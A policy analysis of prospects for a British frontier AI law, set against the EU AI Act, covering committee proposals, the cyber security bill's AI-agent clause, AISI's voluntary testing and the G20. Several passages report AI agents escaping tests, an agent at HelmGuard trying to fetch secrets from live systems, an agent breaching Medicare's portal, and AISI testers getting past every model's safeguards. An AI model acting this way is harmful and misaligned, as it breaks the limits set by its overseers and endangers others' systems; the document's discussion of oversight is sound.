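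The next promise may deserve more weight than the earlier ones, because Burnham has taken personal charge of the subject and ministers can no longer describe the risks as distant. But he has not yet made such a promise himself. The record up to early December 2026 suggests that a government bill placing duties on frontier developers is less likely than not to reach Parliament before the end of 2027. A King's Speech that named the bill, or a published draft, would justify raising that estimate, because ministers have produced neither since the 2024 manifesto.

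## What a British law might contain, set against the EU rules

Ministers have not said what a frontier AI law would require, so the detailed proposals come from parliamentary committees, individual MPs and peers, and campaigners. The fullest set is *Guardrails for growth*, which the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published on 18 November 2026. The committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next session of Parliament, and a new regulator, separate from AISI, to enforce it.

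The committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) describes a hearing on 13 October at which former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic explained the safety concerns that had led them to leave. The MPs put this evidence directly to OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind. Developers assured the committee that they would not release unsafe models. But the committee found that companies set different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether their systems meet them, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*.

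### The ten gaps

British law does not define which harms from AI are unacceptable or how much risk is too much. The committee lists this gap first and wants ministers to fill it, because they answer to Parliament. AISI would supply the technical evidence and the regulator would enforce the limits. Ministers will find the limits hard to set because people still disagree about what the risks are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them (Rough, 2026, *AI safety*, House of Commons Library briefing).

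Several other gaps concern what officials can find out. AISI has no legal right of access to models. According to Rowe's *MPs on AI*, the Commons science committee reported in 2024 that the institute could not get access to some developers' models to test them before release, and asked the next government to name any company that had refused. The business committee now wants statutory access. It would also require developers of designated high-risk systems to back up their safety claims and give independent evaluators "meaningful access".

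Those developers would need a safety assessment, open to independent scrutiny, before deployment. A material change in a system's capabilities, safeguards or use would trigger a new one. This partly answers the objection, reported by the lawyers Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026) in *AI & Human Rights*, that a single check soon goes out of date because developers keep updating AI after release.

The committee would make developers report incidents and near misses. A near miss might be an agent that escapes its test environment but does no damage before someone stops it. Regulators can learn as much from such a case as from a successful attack, and companies have more reason to keep quiet about it.

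Staff may be the only people who know about a problem, but former employees said that contractual restrictions and financial disincentives keep people from raising concerns. The committee therefore recommends protected channels for whistleblowers.

The most forceful proposals would let the regulator pause high-risk training and testing, delay or prohibit deployment, and suspend a service whose risks the company cannot control. These powers would fill two of the gaps, on internal controls and on the power to halt. They are also relevant to a third, the release of models that nobody can recall after people have copied them widely. For an open-weight model, the power to prohibit deployment is far more useful than the power to suspend a service, because there may be no single service to suspend.

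The last gap is liability. The committee wants the law to make clear who is responsible at each point in the supply chain and to give people who are harmed a way to seek redress. It also wants criminal offences for harmful misuse of AI and for activities that enable it.

### A duty to prevent harm

Filling the ten gaps would require at least ten specific rules. The committee also proposes a broad statutory duty on AI developers to prevent harm. It treats this duty as one of five approaches that must work together, alongside targeted rules, a framework of digital rights, criminal law and an international convention.

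Britain has long experience of general duties. Under the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, employers must protect their workers, and other people their work affects, "so far as is reasonably practicable". A prosecutor can bring a case without a rule about the particular machine that hurt someone, and the employer then has to prove that it could not reasonably have done more.

If Parliament gave AI developers a similar duty, a company whose agents escaped through an unforeseen weakness could be in breach even though no regulation mentioned that weakness. The duty would also stay useful for longer than a list of tests, because officials could raise their expectations as the technology changed without going back to Parliament.

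The drawback of a general duty is that a company cannot know beforehand how much it must do to comply. Courts usually judge what is reasonable partly by what competent firms do, and for factories they can draw on decades of practice. Only a few companies build frontier models, and they may all share the same bad practices. A regulator would have to publish detailed guidance before the duty meant much, and that guidance would be something like the specific rules that the duty is supposed to outlast.

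### The ten gaps against the AI Act

The table compares the committee's list with the AI Act and related EU law.

| Gap in Britain | What the EU has | What the committee would add |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable harms and risk thresholds | **Part.** A definition of systemic risk and a list of banned practices, but no limit on how much risk a model may carry | Limits set by ministers |
| Access to models | **Yes.** Powers to demand information and test models, including access to their weights | Little |
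| Independent verification | **Part.** The Commission can appoint outside experts, and the Code asks signatories to use independent evaluators, with exceptions | A power to require verification of any safety claim |
| Training, testing, internal use and containment | **Part, and disputed.** Duties on security and development risks, with doubt about unreleased models | Safeguards that clearly apply during development |
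| Safety evidence before deployment | **Part.** Providers must assess and reduce risks themselves | Independent scrutiny of the assessment |
| Incident reporting | **Yes, for serious incidents** | Near misses |
| Power to stop | **Part.** Restriction, withdrawal or recall of models on the market | A power to pause training and testing |
| Irreversible release | **Part.** Full safety duties for the most capable open-weight models, but no separate release rule | Safeguards specific to such releases |
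| Liability and redress | **Mostly outside the AI Act,** in product liability law | A liability regime for the whole supply chain |
| Whistleblowers | **Yes.** Legal protection for people who report breaches, and an AI Office reporting tool | Little |

The EU already has most of what the committee wants on access, serious incidents and whistleblowers, and its rules partly fill six more gaps. If Parliament enacted the whole plan, Britain would go from having no frontier AI law to having a stricter one than the EU's. Meeting the British rules would then satisfy much of Article 55, but developers that already comply with Article 55 could still have more to do in Britain.

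A British law would differ most from the EU rules on models that have not left the company. The committee would apply its safeguards from the start of development, which would avoid the EU's dispute over escapes from testing.

The EU has less law on AI liability than its reputation suggests. The Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 and abandoned it in 2025. A revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. But it compensates only individuals, so a company hacked by an AI agent could not claim under it. Britain's equivalent law dates from 1987, and it is doubtful whether it covers downloaded software.

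### The human rights committee's bill

Two months before the business committee reported, the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a different sort of law. Its inquiry began in July 2025, before attacks by AI agents had made the news, and received more than 70 written submissions. Its report of 14 September 2026 made 20 recommendations, according to *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI law* (Rijo, 2026).

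The committee is concerned about discrimination, privacy and the right to a remedy. Its examples include profiling of prisoners that disproportionately affects Black and minority ethnic people, software that flags workers for discipline without reasonable cause, and facial recognition in public places. In each case, the people affected may not know that AI has been used on them and have little chance of challenging the result.

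The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) sets out a bill that would regulate AI systems by level of risk. Low-risk systems would have few obligations. Some high-risk systems would need approval before use, and Parliament would ban some uses after a public consultation on the details. Everyone in the supply chain would have to take steps to prevent unacceptable risks to human rights, with stricter requirements for those who have more control or whose systems pose graver risks.

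The human rights committee's proposal looks much like the EU's AI Act. In ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*, Sophie Sheldon, a partner at Simmons & Simmons, described one possible outcome as "a more EU AI Act-style framework". The proposal would be stricter in at least one respect, because it would require an official's prior approval, whereas the EU lets the providers of most stand-alone high-risk systems assess their own compliance.

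The committee also wants a single statutory AI body that can write codes of practice and punish companies. At least 13 existing regulators have some responsibility for AI. Regulators had told the committee in February that they would prefer a body to coordinate them, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*. They argued that a regulator who knows a field is best placed to judge how people use AI in it.

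The regulators were more worried about money than about missing powers. The Equality and Human Rights Commission's budget has stood at £17.1 million since 2012, which its chair called equivalent to a 35% cut. The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, said that the problems AI poses for privacy were not "insurmountable under the current legislation", according to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*. A new AI Act would do little for someone with a discrimination claim if the equality regulator still could not afford to investigate it.

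Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour member of the committee, replied that drugs also raise questions about privacy and rights, yet no developed country would do without a medicines regulator. Her comparison works better for AI models than for their uses, because a hospital regulator knows more about diagnosis than a central AI body would, but no existing regulator specialises in training frontier models. Ofcom, the Information Commissioner's Office and the Equality and Human Rights Commission have no power to approve or refuse a new AI product.

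One possible compromise is for a new regulator to supervise models and for existing regulators to supervise how they are used. The EU divides the work in much the same way, between the AI Office and national authorities.

### Rights and security lead to different laws

The business and human rights committees both want a bill and a regulator, but their proposals differ more than this suggests, as two cases show.

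Suppose a warehouse company in Leeds buys software, built on a small non-frontier model, that monitors its staff and recommends whom to discipline. The software marks down disabled workers because they move more slowly. A rights-based bill would cover both the software's maker and the warehouse company, and give the workers a way to find out about this and complain. A security-based bill limited to designated high-risk systems would probably leave the case to existing equality and data protection law.

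Suppose a developer's unreleased model breaks out of a test and shuts down the warehouse's computers. The security-based bill would deal with this directly, through rules on containment and incident reports and the regulator's power to pause testing. A rights-based bill might also cover it, since the human rights committee wants due diligence during design and development as well as deployment. But a lawyer would have to show that the cyberattack was a risk to human rights, which would be an awkward argument to make.

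The two bills overlap on the most powerful systems. According to Mondaq, the human rights committee's list of proposed prohibitions also includes developing very powerful systems, such as artificial superintelligence. A human rights law would then cover a subject usually associated with national security. This is the proposal ministers seem least likely to accept, since they rejected a ban on superintelligence the same month.

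Combining both approaches in one bill would please more MPs but take longer to draft. It would also give more industries a reason to lobby against it. A government that wanted the frontier rules soon would do better to pass them separately.

### Private members' and campaign bills

Backbench MPs and peers have proposed their own laws without waiting for the government. Lord Holmes's bill would create an AI Authority, mainly to coordinate existing regulators and find gaps between them. It would also require companies that use AI to appoint a responsible officer. The bill contains much less about dangerous models than either committee's plan.

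Holmes also secured a Lords debate on 4 June 2026. Baroness Alexander of Cleveden, a Labour peer, said in the debate that cross-sector regulation "will come" and that the only question was when, according to Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 4th June 2026* (2026). She compared AI to nuclear technology, which also has civil and military uses. But governments developed nuclear technology in their own laboratories, while private companies are developing AI, and she thought this partly explained why politicians were squeamish about regulating AI.

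Alex Sobel, who chairs the human rights committee, is also behind the bill to ban superintelligence. Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like* calls it the latest in a series of private members' bills to curb or control AI development. A campaigner's article in LabourList had proposed a similar law in December 2025. That proposal would make the pursuit of superintelligence illegal, would have companies monitored to enforce the ban, and would apply only to the most powerful systems.

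The LabourList plan would make AISI the regulator because it already has the expertise. The business committee wants the regulator to be separate from AISI. Combining the roles would save time and avoid a contest for scarce specialists, but developers might share less with AISI if it could fine them for what it found. They now show it models without any legal duty to do so. A separate regulator would reduce that risk, although developers would still worry if AISI passed its findings on.

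Neither Holmes's bill nor Sobel's has much chance of becoming law without the government's support, because it controls most of Parliament's time. The bills are more likely to be useful as drafts that a later government can reuse. A ban on superintelligence would go further than the EU rules, which regulate the most capable models but do not ban anyone from building them.

### Which design would be closest to the EU

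Legal alignment between a British act and the EU's AI Act would depend on the duties the British act places on frontier developers, not on similarities in title or structure.

**A narrow frontier safety act** would apply to the few companies with the most capable models. Parliament could copy the four duties in Article 55 of the EU AI Act: evaluation, risk reduction, incident reporting and cybersecurity. To define who is covered, it could use the EU's computation threshold or designate companies by name. The regulator could accept the EU's Code of Practice as one way to comply. A short bill could therefore align British law closely with the EU rules.

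Peter Kyle's 2024 plan for compulsory testing would have matched the Commission's power to evaluate models but little else, leaving Britain without the EU's duties to reduce risks and report incidents. The business committee's proposal would go further than the EU rules on training and internal use.

**A comprehensive AI act**, such as the human rights committee proposes, would look most like the European law, with risk levels, banned uses and rules for hiring software. But the EU put its duties on frontier models in a separate chapter. A British act without such a chapter would align with EU rules on hiring software but leave frontier developers almost untouched. The committee's act would probably include one, since the committee wants its risk levels to cover models as well as systems.

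Time is a bigger difficulty. The AI Act took more than three years from proposal to adoption, and most of its high-risk duties still do not apply. A British government that began in 2027 could easily spend the rest of this Parliament legislating on hiring, policing and copyright before it reached frontier models.

**A general duty to prevent harm** is the furthest from the EU rules in form, though Article 55's open-ended duty to reduce systemic risks is a mild version. The British duty could cover ordinary harms as well as systemic ones, and a court would decide whether the company had done enough. In practice the results might be similar if the regulator approved a code like the EU's. Under British health and safety law, companies can depart from an approved code, but if prosecuted they must show that they complied with the law in some other way.

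The narrow act is therefore the best route to legal alignment on frontier AI, if it includes all four European duties, not just testing. The comprehensive act could achieve the same alignment but would take longer, and a general duty would leave the outcome to the regulator and the courts.

Whether Parliament writes the details into the act or leaves them to ministers will affect how long any alignment with the EU lasts. The business committee says regulation must become more flexible to keep pace with the technology, which usually means letting ministers fill in rules later. Ministers could then follow changes to the EU rules without a new act, but a later government could also use that power to remove the British rules.

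Technology companies told a hearing of the human rights committee on 25 February that they would welcome more harmonised global standards, according to Computer Weekly's *Transnational AI regulation needed to protect human rights in the UK*. Meta and Microsoft both sent executives. Meta had refused to sign the EU's Code seven months earlier, so companies that support common standards may not support the EU's.

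### Whether British law can reach foreign developers

The obvious objection to all these designs is that Parliament cannot govern companies in California or Hangzhou. British inspectors have no power to enter an American data centre, and an American court may refuse to enforce a British fine.

Parliament can make compliance a condition of doing business in Britain. It already has with the Online Safety Act 2023, which applies to foreign websites with a significant number of British users. Many large foreign platforms have changed their services to comply, but the American message board 4chan has not. Ofcom fined it £20,000 in October 2025. 4chan, which had already sued Ofcom in an American court, refused to pay.

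A British regulator could enforce a law against frontier developers more easily than against 4chan. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, OpenAI and Anthropic have offices there, and all three sell to British companies and public bodies. A regulator could therefore affect their staff, revenue and contracts. A developer of open-weight models with no office or customers in Britain would be about as hard to regulate as 4chan, because people could keep downloading its models from abroad.

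Market access also gives developers a stronger reason to comply with some duties than with others. Few frontier developers would leave Britain over risk assessments and incident reports that they already prepare for the EU. But a developer might leave rather than obey an order to stop a training run in California, because obeying could cost it far more than its British sales are worth. Britain could enforce such an order directly only against work done in Britain.

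The committee's plan is easier to enforce where it copies the EU rules than where it goes further. This is a reason to start with the EU duties and seek the power to pause training through an international agreement, or at least jointly with the countries where the training happens. The committee also wants an international convention, but insists that talks must not delay safeguards at home.

### What the committee reports can show

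Governments normally reply to select committee reports within two months, so the reply to the business committee is due by about 18 January 2027. The committee also asked ministers to publish their aims for the G20 presidency within three months, which would mean mid-February.

The reply to the human rights committee was due by 14 November 2026. Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* says the deadline passed "with no commitments", which could mean that the reply made no commitments or that there was no reply. The charity has joined other organisations in a letter of complaint to the prime minister.

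Past experience is a rough guide to whether ministers will accept the committee's recommendations. Meghan Benton and Meg Russell, political scientists who studied seven Commons committees from 1997 to 2010, found that governments accepted about 40% of their recommendations. About a third of the recommendations for significant policy change succeeded. A frontier AI law with a new regulator would be a significant change, although Labour has already promised some version of it. Ministers may well agree with the committee's aims, accept a few of the less demanding recommendations and decline to name a date for a bill.

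The history of recommendations on AI is less encouraging. In February 2024 a Lords committee called for mandatory safety tests of high-risk models, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs* (2024). The committee did so even though it thought fears of human extinction were exaggerated. Nearly three years later, the tests are still voluntary.

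The reports are better evidence of what a bill could contain than of whether there will be one. The business committee has seven Labour members, two Conservatives and two Liberal Democrats, so a law that followed its report would have some support outside the governing party. The committee has no member from Reform UK.

Committees can influence ministers without winning formal acceptance. When Burnham set out his four principles on 30 November, Byrne told him that they echoed the committee's report. Byrne had an interest in seeing a resemblance, but the principles and the report do overlap on incident reporting and independent verification. Burnham left out the regulator and its power to stop a developer. If the January reply mentions either, even as a subject for consultation, that will be a bigger change in the government's position than another statement of principles.

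## British action without a frontier AI law

Ministers have acted on AI risk without a frontier AI law, using a cyber security bill near the end of its passage through Parliament, a testing institute that works by agreement with developers, and several hundred million pounds of new spending. The bill matters most for legal alignment, because in October the government added a clause on AI agents that might apply to the companies that build them.

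### Who would have to report a cyberattack

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would extend 2018 regulations that place security duties on organisations whose failure would disrupt daily life. According to the government's factsheet, *Summary of the Bill*, the regulations already cover energy, transport, health, drinking water and digital infrastructure, along with online marketplaces, search engines and cloud computing. The bill would add data centres, medium and large firms that run other organisations' IT, and companies that manage electricity use by large numbers of smart appliances.

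Regulators could also designate "critical suppliers" to any of these organisations. The factsheet's example is a company that supplied pathology services to the NHS. A cyberattack on the company in June 2024 led to more than 11,000 postponed appointments and procedures, and contributed to a patient's death.

Under the present rules, an organisation must report an incident within 72 hours, but only if it has done harm, according to Mondaq's *Cyber Security And Resilience Bill Progresses Through Parliament*. The bill would require a first notice within 24 hours and a full report within 72. It would also cover breaches that could do harm but have not yet done so. A hospital that found hackers in its network would have to report the breach even if they had not locked any files.

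Much of the economy would remain outside these rules. The sectors in the factsheet do not include car-making or ordinary shops, although attacks on Jaguar Land Rover and Marks & Spencer were among the most damaging Britain has had. They do not include government departments either, so the reporting rule would apparently not have covered the November attack on the Department for Work and Pensions. Ministers could add sectors later through secondary legislation, without a new act.

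The government introduced the bill in November 2025, and the Commons held its main debate on amendments on 16 June 2026. The Lords then amended it, and MPs considered those amendments on 24 November, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). The bill was still not law at the start of December. Even after the bill becomes law, the 24-hour rule will need secondary legislation and a consultation, so it could be many months before anyone has to follow it.

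### Whether the bill reaches AI developers

On 19 October, a week after Narayan promised to explore stronger protections, the government tabled its amendment on AI. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that the amendment was meant to help the government understand how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats, with secondary legislation and consultation to follow.

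Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, wrote that the resulting clause would let ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models and punish those that refused. Jack Miller of the technology company HelmGuard thought the clause did too little. He wrote in *Cyber security*, a column published after the Commons debate, that it lets the government gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent.

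These accounts are compatible if the power to gather information includes inspections and tests. Much will depend on the secondary legislation. Either way, the clause gives ministers a discretionary power. It does not appear to impose a standing duty on developers to evaluate their models, reduce risks and report incidents, unlike Article 55 of the EU's AI Act.

The bill could affect developers in two other ways. A developer that runs a large data centre or a cloud service would have to report attacks on it. And if a power company relied on a developer's model, a regulator might designate the developer as a critical supplier, as Smith expects. Designation would create a legal duty covering the service that the power company buys, but it would do little about a model still in training.

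Suppose a power company uses an AI agent to balance its network, and the agent cuts off electricity to a town. Under the bill, the power company would have to report this within 24 hours. The agent's developer would have to report it only if a regulator had already designated the developer, though ministers could use the new clause to ask the developer what went wrong. If the developer's unreleased agent instead escaped from a test and broke into a clothing retailer's computer systems, probably nobody would have to report it.

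Near misses are even less likely to reach officials. Miller says companies would report them voluntarily, if at all. An AI agent at his own company tried to fetch secrets from live systems, in an attempt buried 50 to 100 steps into a task. The company's defences stopped it, so there was no incident to investigate. In the Commons, Dame Chi Onwurah pressed the minister to name a case the clause would cover, and he said he might need to answer by letter.

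Even a duty to report would miss some incidents, as the EU has found. Neal Swaelens of Manifold Security told Infosecurity Magazine that an OpenAI agent got into the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and that it took months for anyone to detect and disclose this.

### The stronger amendments

MPs and peers proposed several ways to make the bill tougher on AI. Alex Sobel's "kill switch" amendment would have let ministers shut down AI systems or data centres in an emergency. According to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*, it would have required data centre operators to install shutdown equipment and hold regular exercises. Operators could have challenged a shutdown in the High Court. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed a similar power in the Lords. Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill* reported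 the government's reply that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off".

That reply is right about models running abroad, but less convincing about data centres in Britain, which Sobel's amendment covered. The power might help if someone were using British computers to run a dangerous agent, but it would not have stopped the July attack on Hugging Face unless the agents had been running in Britain.

Lord Birt, a crossbench peer, proposed an amendment, published by UK Parliament, to extend the bill to anyone who "creates software for distribution". A downloadable AI model could well count as software, so the amendment might have brought many AI developers under the bill. It would also have covered thousands of ordinary software firms, and the government has resisted calls to widen the bill that far.

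The amendments closest to a frontier AI law came from Lord Tarassenko, an engineer and crossbench peer. He cited the Hugging Face attack in proposing three on statutory powers for AISI, according to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*. On 30 November, after both Houses had debated the bill, the Prime Minister's Office was still "offering" companies AISI's help with independent evaluation. That wording makes it unlikely that Parliament had just given the institute a right to test their models.

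### How AISI gets access

AISI can test a model only if the developer agrees, and no British law penalises a company that refuses. The two sides agree on what the institute will see and when, and the developer can fix any weaknesses the institute finds before releasing the model.

The institute publishes only part of its results. In 2024 it said it would hold back commercially sensitive material and anything related to national security. Its first Frontier AI Trends Report drew on two years of testing, according to *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, an announcement by DSIT, the former science department. AISI's testers had needed minutes to find a general way around one model's safety rules and several hours with a later generation, but they could still get past the protections of every system they tested.

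The announcement added that protection varied between companies, but did not name those with weaker protection. An institute that depends on companies' consent has a reason to be tactful, because it could lose access to the next model if it published a damaging result.

### The interruption of autumn 2026

In early September the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI. Sir Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, asked Burnham about it in the Commons on 9 September. Burnham replied that AI posed risks to national security but could also help keep people safe, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*. The Cabinet Office said AISI was still working closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the week before, ahead of its public release. It did not say that AISI had tested Anthropic's new model.

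The wider loss of access became public on 12 October, when Narayan announced that AISI had resumed testing frontier models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Infosecurity Magazine reported that the Trump administration had been blocking testing bodies outside the United States from accessing such models. AISI once again had access to major American models before release, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*.

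Official statements confirm that testing was under way in October, but not that the US government had banned it. The Cabinet Office said only that the tests followed work with leading developers "and the US Government". That suggests US consent mattered, but does not explain what the US government had done or why. AISI tested Astra, so a complete ban cannot have been in force at the time, and the restriction either began later or applied only to some models.

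It is also unclear whether Anthropic withheld its model by choice or on the US government's orders. If it was Anthropic's choice, a British law could have given AISI the right to test the model and penalised the company for refusing. If the US government ordered it, the same law would have forced Anthropic to disobey one of the two governments. An American company would probably obey its own government and, if necessary, keep the model out of Britain.

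The interruption shows that voluntary access is fragile, but it is weaker evidence that a statute would have prevented the gap. A ban on all foreign testers would also have applied to the EU's AI Office. The EU offers no useful comparison yet, because the Commission has not announced any attempt to use its legal powers to test a model. Britain apparently negotiated its access back in about five weeks, which is quick for diplomacy, but during that time a developer could have released an untested model in Britain without breaking any frontier AI law.

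### The money

Downing Street's figure of £500 million for AI and cyber security in the Budget covers much more than AISI. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) lists these security items:

| Item | Amount | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute | £120 million | Testing, research and technical standards |
| AI Biosecurity Lab | £100 million | Using AI to detect biological threats |
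| Other biosecurity work | £65 million | Disease surveillance and medical countermeasures |
| Vulnerability centre | £70 million | Using AI to find weaknesses in infrastructure and the wider economy |
| National Cyber Shield | £60 million | Cyber defences that use AI agents |

These add up to £415 million, and the rest of the £500 million may be for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. The trade body techUK puts the whole AI package, which also includes support for British AI companies and local projects, at more than £600 million.

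OpenAI and Anthropic will provide up to another £200 million for the biosecurity lab, as credits for using their models rather than government spending. The credits should help the lab's scientists, but they also make a government laboratory partly dependent on two companies whose models AISI tests. A minister considering a penalty for either company would have to take that dependence into account.

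AISI's new £120 million equals about two years of its present spending. The Associated Press reported that its American counterpart receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's budget, which implies that AISI gets about $80 million, or around £60 million. The Treasury did not say how many years the new money has to last. It will pay for more testers and better tests, but it does not give AISI a right to see a model.

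### The directors' letter

AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to Burnham on 29 November about what their tests might mean. The next day, Downing Street published their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) and Burnham read parts of it to MPs. Some of its claims are more certain than others.

The firmest evidence comes from AISI's measurements of the length of cyber tasks AI can complete on its own. AISI had found that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 the doubling time had fallen to under five months, and the strongest models since then have been improving faster still, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. These results come from tests, which may be easier than attacking a well-defended organisation.

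The directors also wrote that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that there was "no reliable evidence" they would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. The directors were describing a lack of evidence, which does not mean that the techniques will fail.

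Their main warning was that AI capabilities could outpace people's ability to oversee and control them, but they added that they "remain highly uncertain". In the passages LBC quoted, they were equally uncertain whether AI could build more capable AI without any human involvement.

The passages Burnham read contain no call for a law. Someone who wants one could reply that uncertainty is a good reason to let officials collect more information, because opening a model to testers burdens a developer far less than halting its development. Someone who prefers to wait could argue that the government should not base permanent rules on a forecast its own experts doubt. The uncertainty is a stronger reason to give officials a right of access to models than to impose a ban or a licensing system.

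### Whether AISI should have legal powers

The business committee wants AISI to have statutory access, and the events of September strengthen its case. At present, a company that cooperates lets officials look for faults in its model, while one that refuses avoids that scrutiny. A legal right of access would apply to both. It would also let AISI publish an unwelcome result without worrying that the company would withhold its next model.

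Stuart Harvey, chief executive of the data company Datactic, suggested making transparency a condition of operating in Britain. He told ITPro that AI companies were unlikely to be transparent voluntarily. His proposal would work only if companies valued the British market more than their secrecy.

People who oppose new powers worry that developers would become less cooperative. Testers often need a developer's engineers to explain how a model works, and a law can compel access more easily than this kind of help. Once a statute sets out what a company must provide, the company's lawyers may advise it to provide nothing more. The separate regulator that the business committee proposes would reduce this risk.

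Smith makes a different objection, that Britain depends on American and Chinese models, including for its own cyber defences, and cannot risk delaying their arrival. She cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that, compared with the United States, developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU.

The dependence is real. In June MPs voted by 255 to 77 against making the government publish a strategy for reducing reliance on foreign technology, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). Ministers say that AI pilots have already helped to find and fix more than 1,000 potential weaknesses in government systems. But the figures on delays support Smith's argument less than they seem to. Britain had delays of 7% without a frontier AI law, so something else must have caused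 them. The extra four percentage points in the EU might be due to the AI Act, but they could also come from the EU's rules on data protection or competition.

The best design would give AISI a narrow right to test the most capable models before release in Britain and leave penalties to a separate regulator. This would formalise what most leading developers already accept, so the risk to cooperation is modest. But only an agreement with Washington could protect Britain against another American ban.

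### A step towards a law, or a substitute for one

In October the Cabinet Office called the government's measures "the first steps on a longer journey", and some evidence supports this. The clause on AI agents gives ministers a new basis for rules. AISI is developing standards that a future act could adopt, and its testers would be ready to carry out compulsory tests.

The same measures could also make a law less likely. After the next serious incident, ministers can point to a new clause, a larger institute and better cyber defences. The bill has taken up parliamentary time, and MPs may be reluctant to return to AI soon after passing it. Ministers can also say that compulsion is unnecessary as long as companies give AISI access, but if the companies stop, a law might be too slow to help.

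Voluntary regulation in Britain has sometimes led to a statutory regulator and sometimes taken the place of one. In 1985 two medical bodies set up a voluntary authority to license IVF and embryo research, and in 1991 a statutory regulator replaced it. Newspapers set up the Press Complaints Commission in 1991 to avoid a statutory body. Two years later an official review concluded it had failed and recommended a statutory tribunal, but ministers declined and the commission lasted until 2014. One difference was that many doctors and scientists wanted a law, partly to protect their research from a ban, whereas the newspapers fought one.

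The National Cyber Action Plan will be an early sign of what ministers intend. In April the Cabinet Office's *Call to action for AI companies to work with UK Government* promised it for the summer, and it is now due on 9 December. The plan will include a voluntary pledge for businesses to make cyber security a board responsibility, join a free warning service and require basic security certificates from their suppliers. None of these measures concerns the development of AI models. A promise in the plan to consult on reporting by AI developers would support the government's claim to be taking first steps.

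For now, the measures look more like a substitute for a frontier AI law. Ministers have chosen powers they can use after an incident and have left testing before release to voluntary agreement. They could extend the bill's rules to developers through secondary legislation, which seems more likely in 2027 than a separate frontier AI act. This would bring Britain closer to the EU's approach, but only to a limited extent, because developers would have to answer questions about incidents in Britain but would not have to assess and reduce their models' risks beforehand.

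## Pressure from the G20, the United States, companies and voters

When MPs asked Andy Burnham on 30 November about a dedicated AI bill, he indicated that countries should agree on common AI safety principles before Britain passes its own law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). British legislation therefore depends partly on other governments, especially that of the United States. The EU already has an AI law, which outside pressure could weaken, preserve or extend.

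### The Manchester Compact

Burnham hopes that G20 leaders will adopt his four principles as a "Manchester Compact" at their 2027 summit. The summit will take place on 27 and 28 November, according to the Cabinet Office's *Manchester to host world leaders at the 2027 G20 Summit* (2026). The G20 consists of 19 countries, the EU and the African Union, so the EU would be asked to agree in its own right. EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) notes that the Compact is still a proposal that Burnham is asking other governments to support.

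Britain takes over the G20 presidency at the Miami summit in December 2026. Before then, AISI is due to publish details of new international standards "for discussion", the Prime Minister's Office says.

Burnham chose the G20 because of its record after the 2008 financial crisis. He told the United Nations in September that small G20 working groups had agreed principles at that time for each country to put into practice, according to ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU para proteger "infraestructuras críticas"* (2026). The regulation of derivatives gives his argument some support. In 2009 G20 leaders agreed that banks should settle standard derivatives contracts through central clearing houses by the end of 2012. The agreement was not binding, but the US Congress passed a law requiring this in 2010 and the EU did so in 2012, although the EU's clearing duty did not start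 until 2016.

The G20's record on AI is less encouraging. In 2019 its leaders endorsed principles on AI transparency, safety and accountability, but these were general and left each government to decide what to do about them. The EU went on to write the AI Act, while Britain left AI to its existing regulators, and both could say they were following the principles. The derivatives agreement, by contrast, had named a specific action and a deadline, and an international board checked progress.

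Burnham's four principles look more like those of 2019. The EU and Britain could both sign the one on independent checks without changing their laws, because it calls for experts to be able to check developers but does not specify who must give them access. The EU could cite the Commission's power to evaluate models, and Britain could cite AISI, which tests models when developers agree. A G20 declaration is also not a treaty, and even a treaty changes British law only when Parliament legislates.

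G20 members agreed in September 2026 on principles for emerging technologies that aim to speed up innovation and investment, according to IANS's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026). Two months later, the European Commission was sending OpenAI and Anthropic more questions under the AI Act.

A stronger Compact would need American consent, which looks unlikely. *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (Stan, 2026) reported that, before that September meeting, a White House official said the United States would press G20 members not to create new bodies to govern AI. The American presidency has also cut the G20's 16 working groups to four tracks and built the Miami agenda around deregulation, energy and technology, according to NDTV Profit's *Navigating A Narrowed Agenda*. Britain can set a different agenda for 2027, but the G20 works by consensus.

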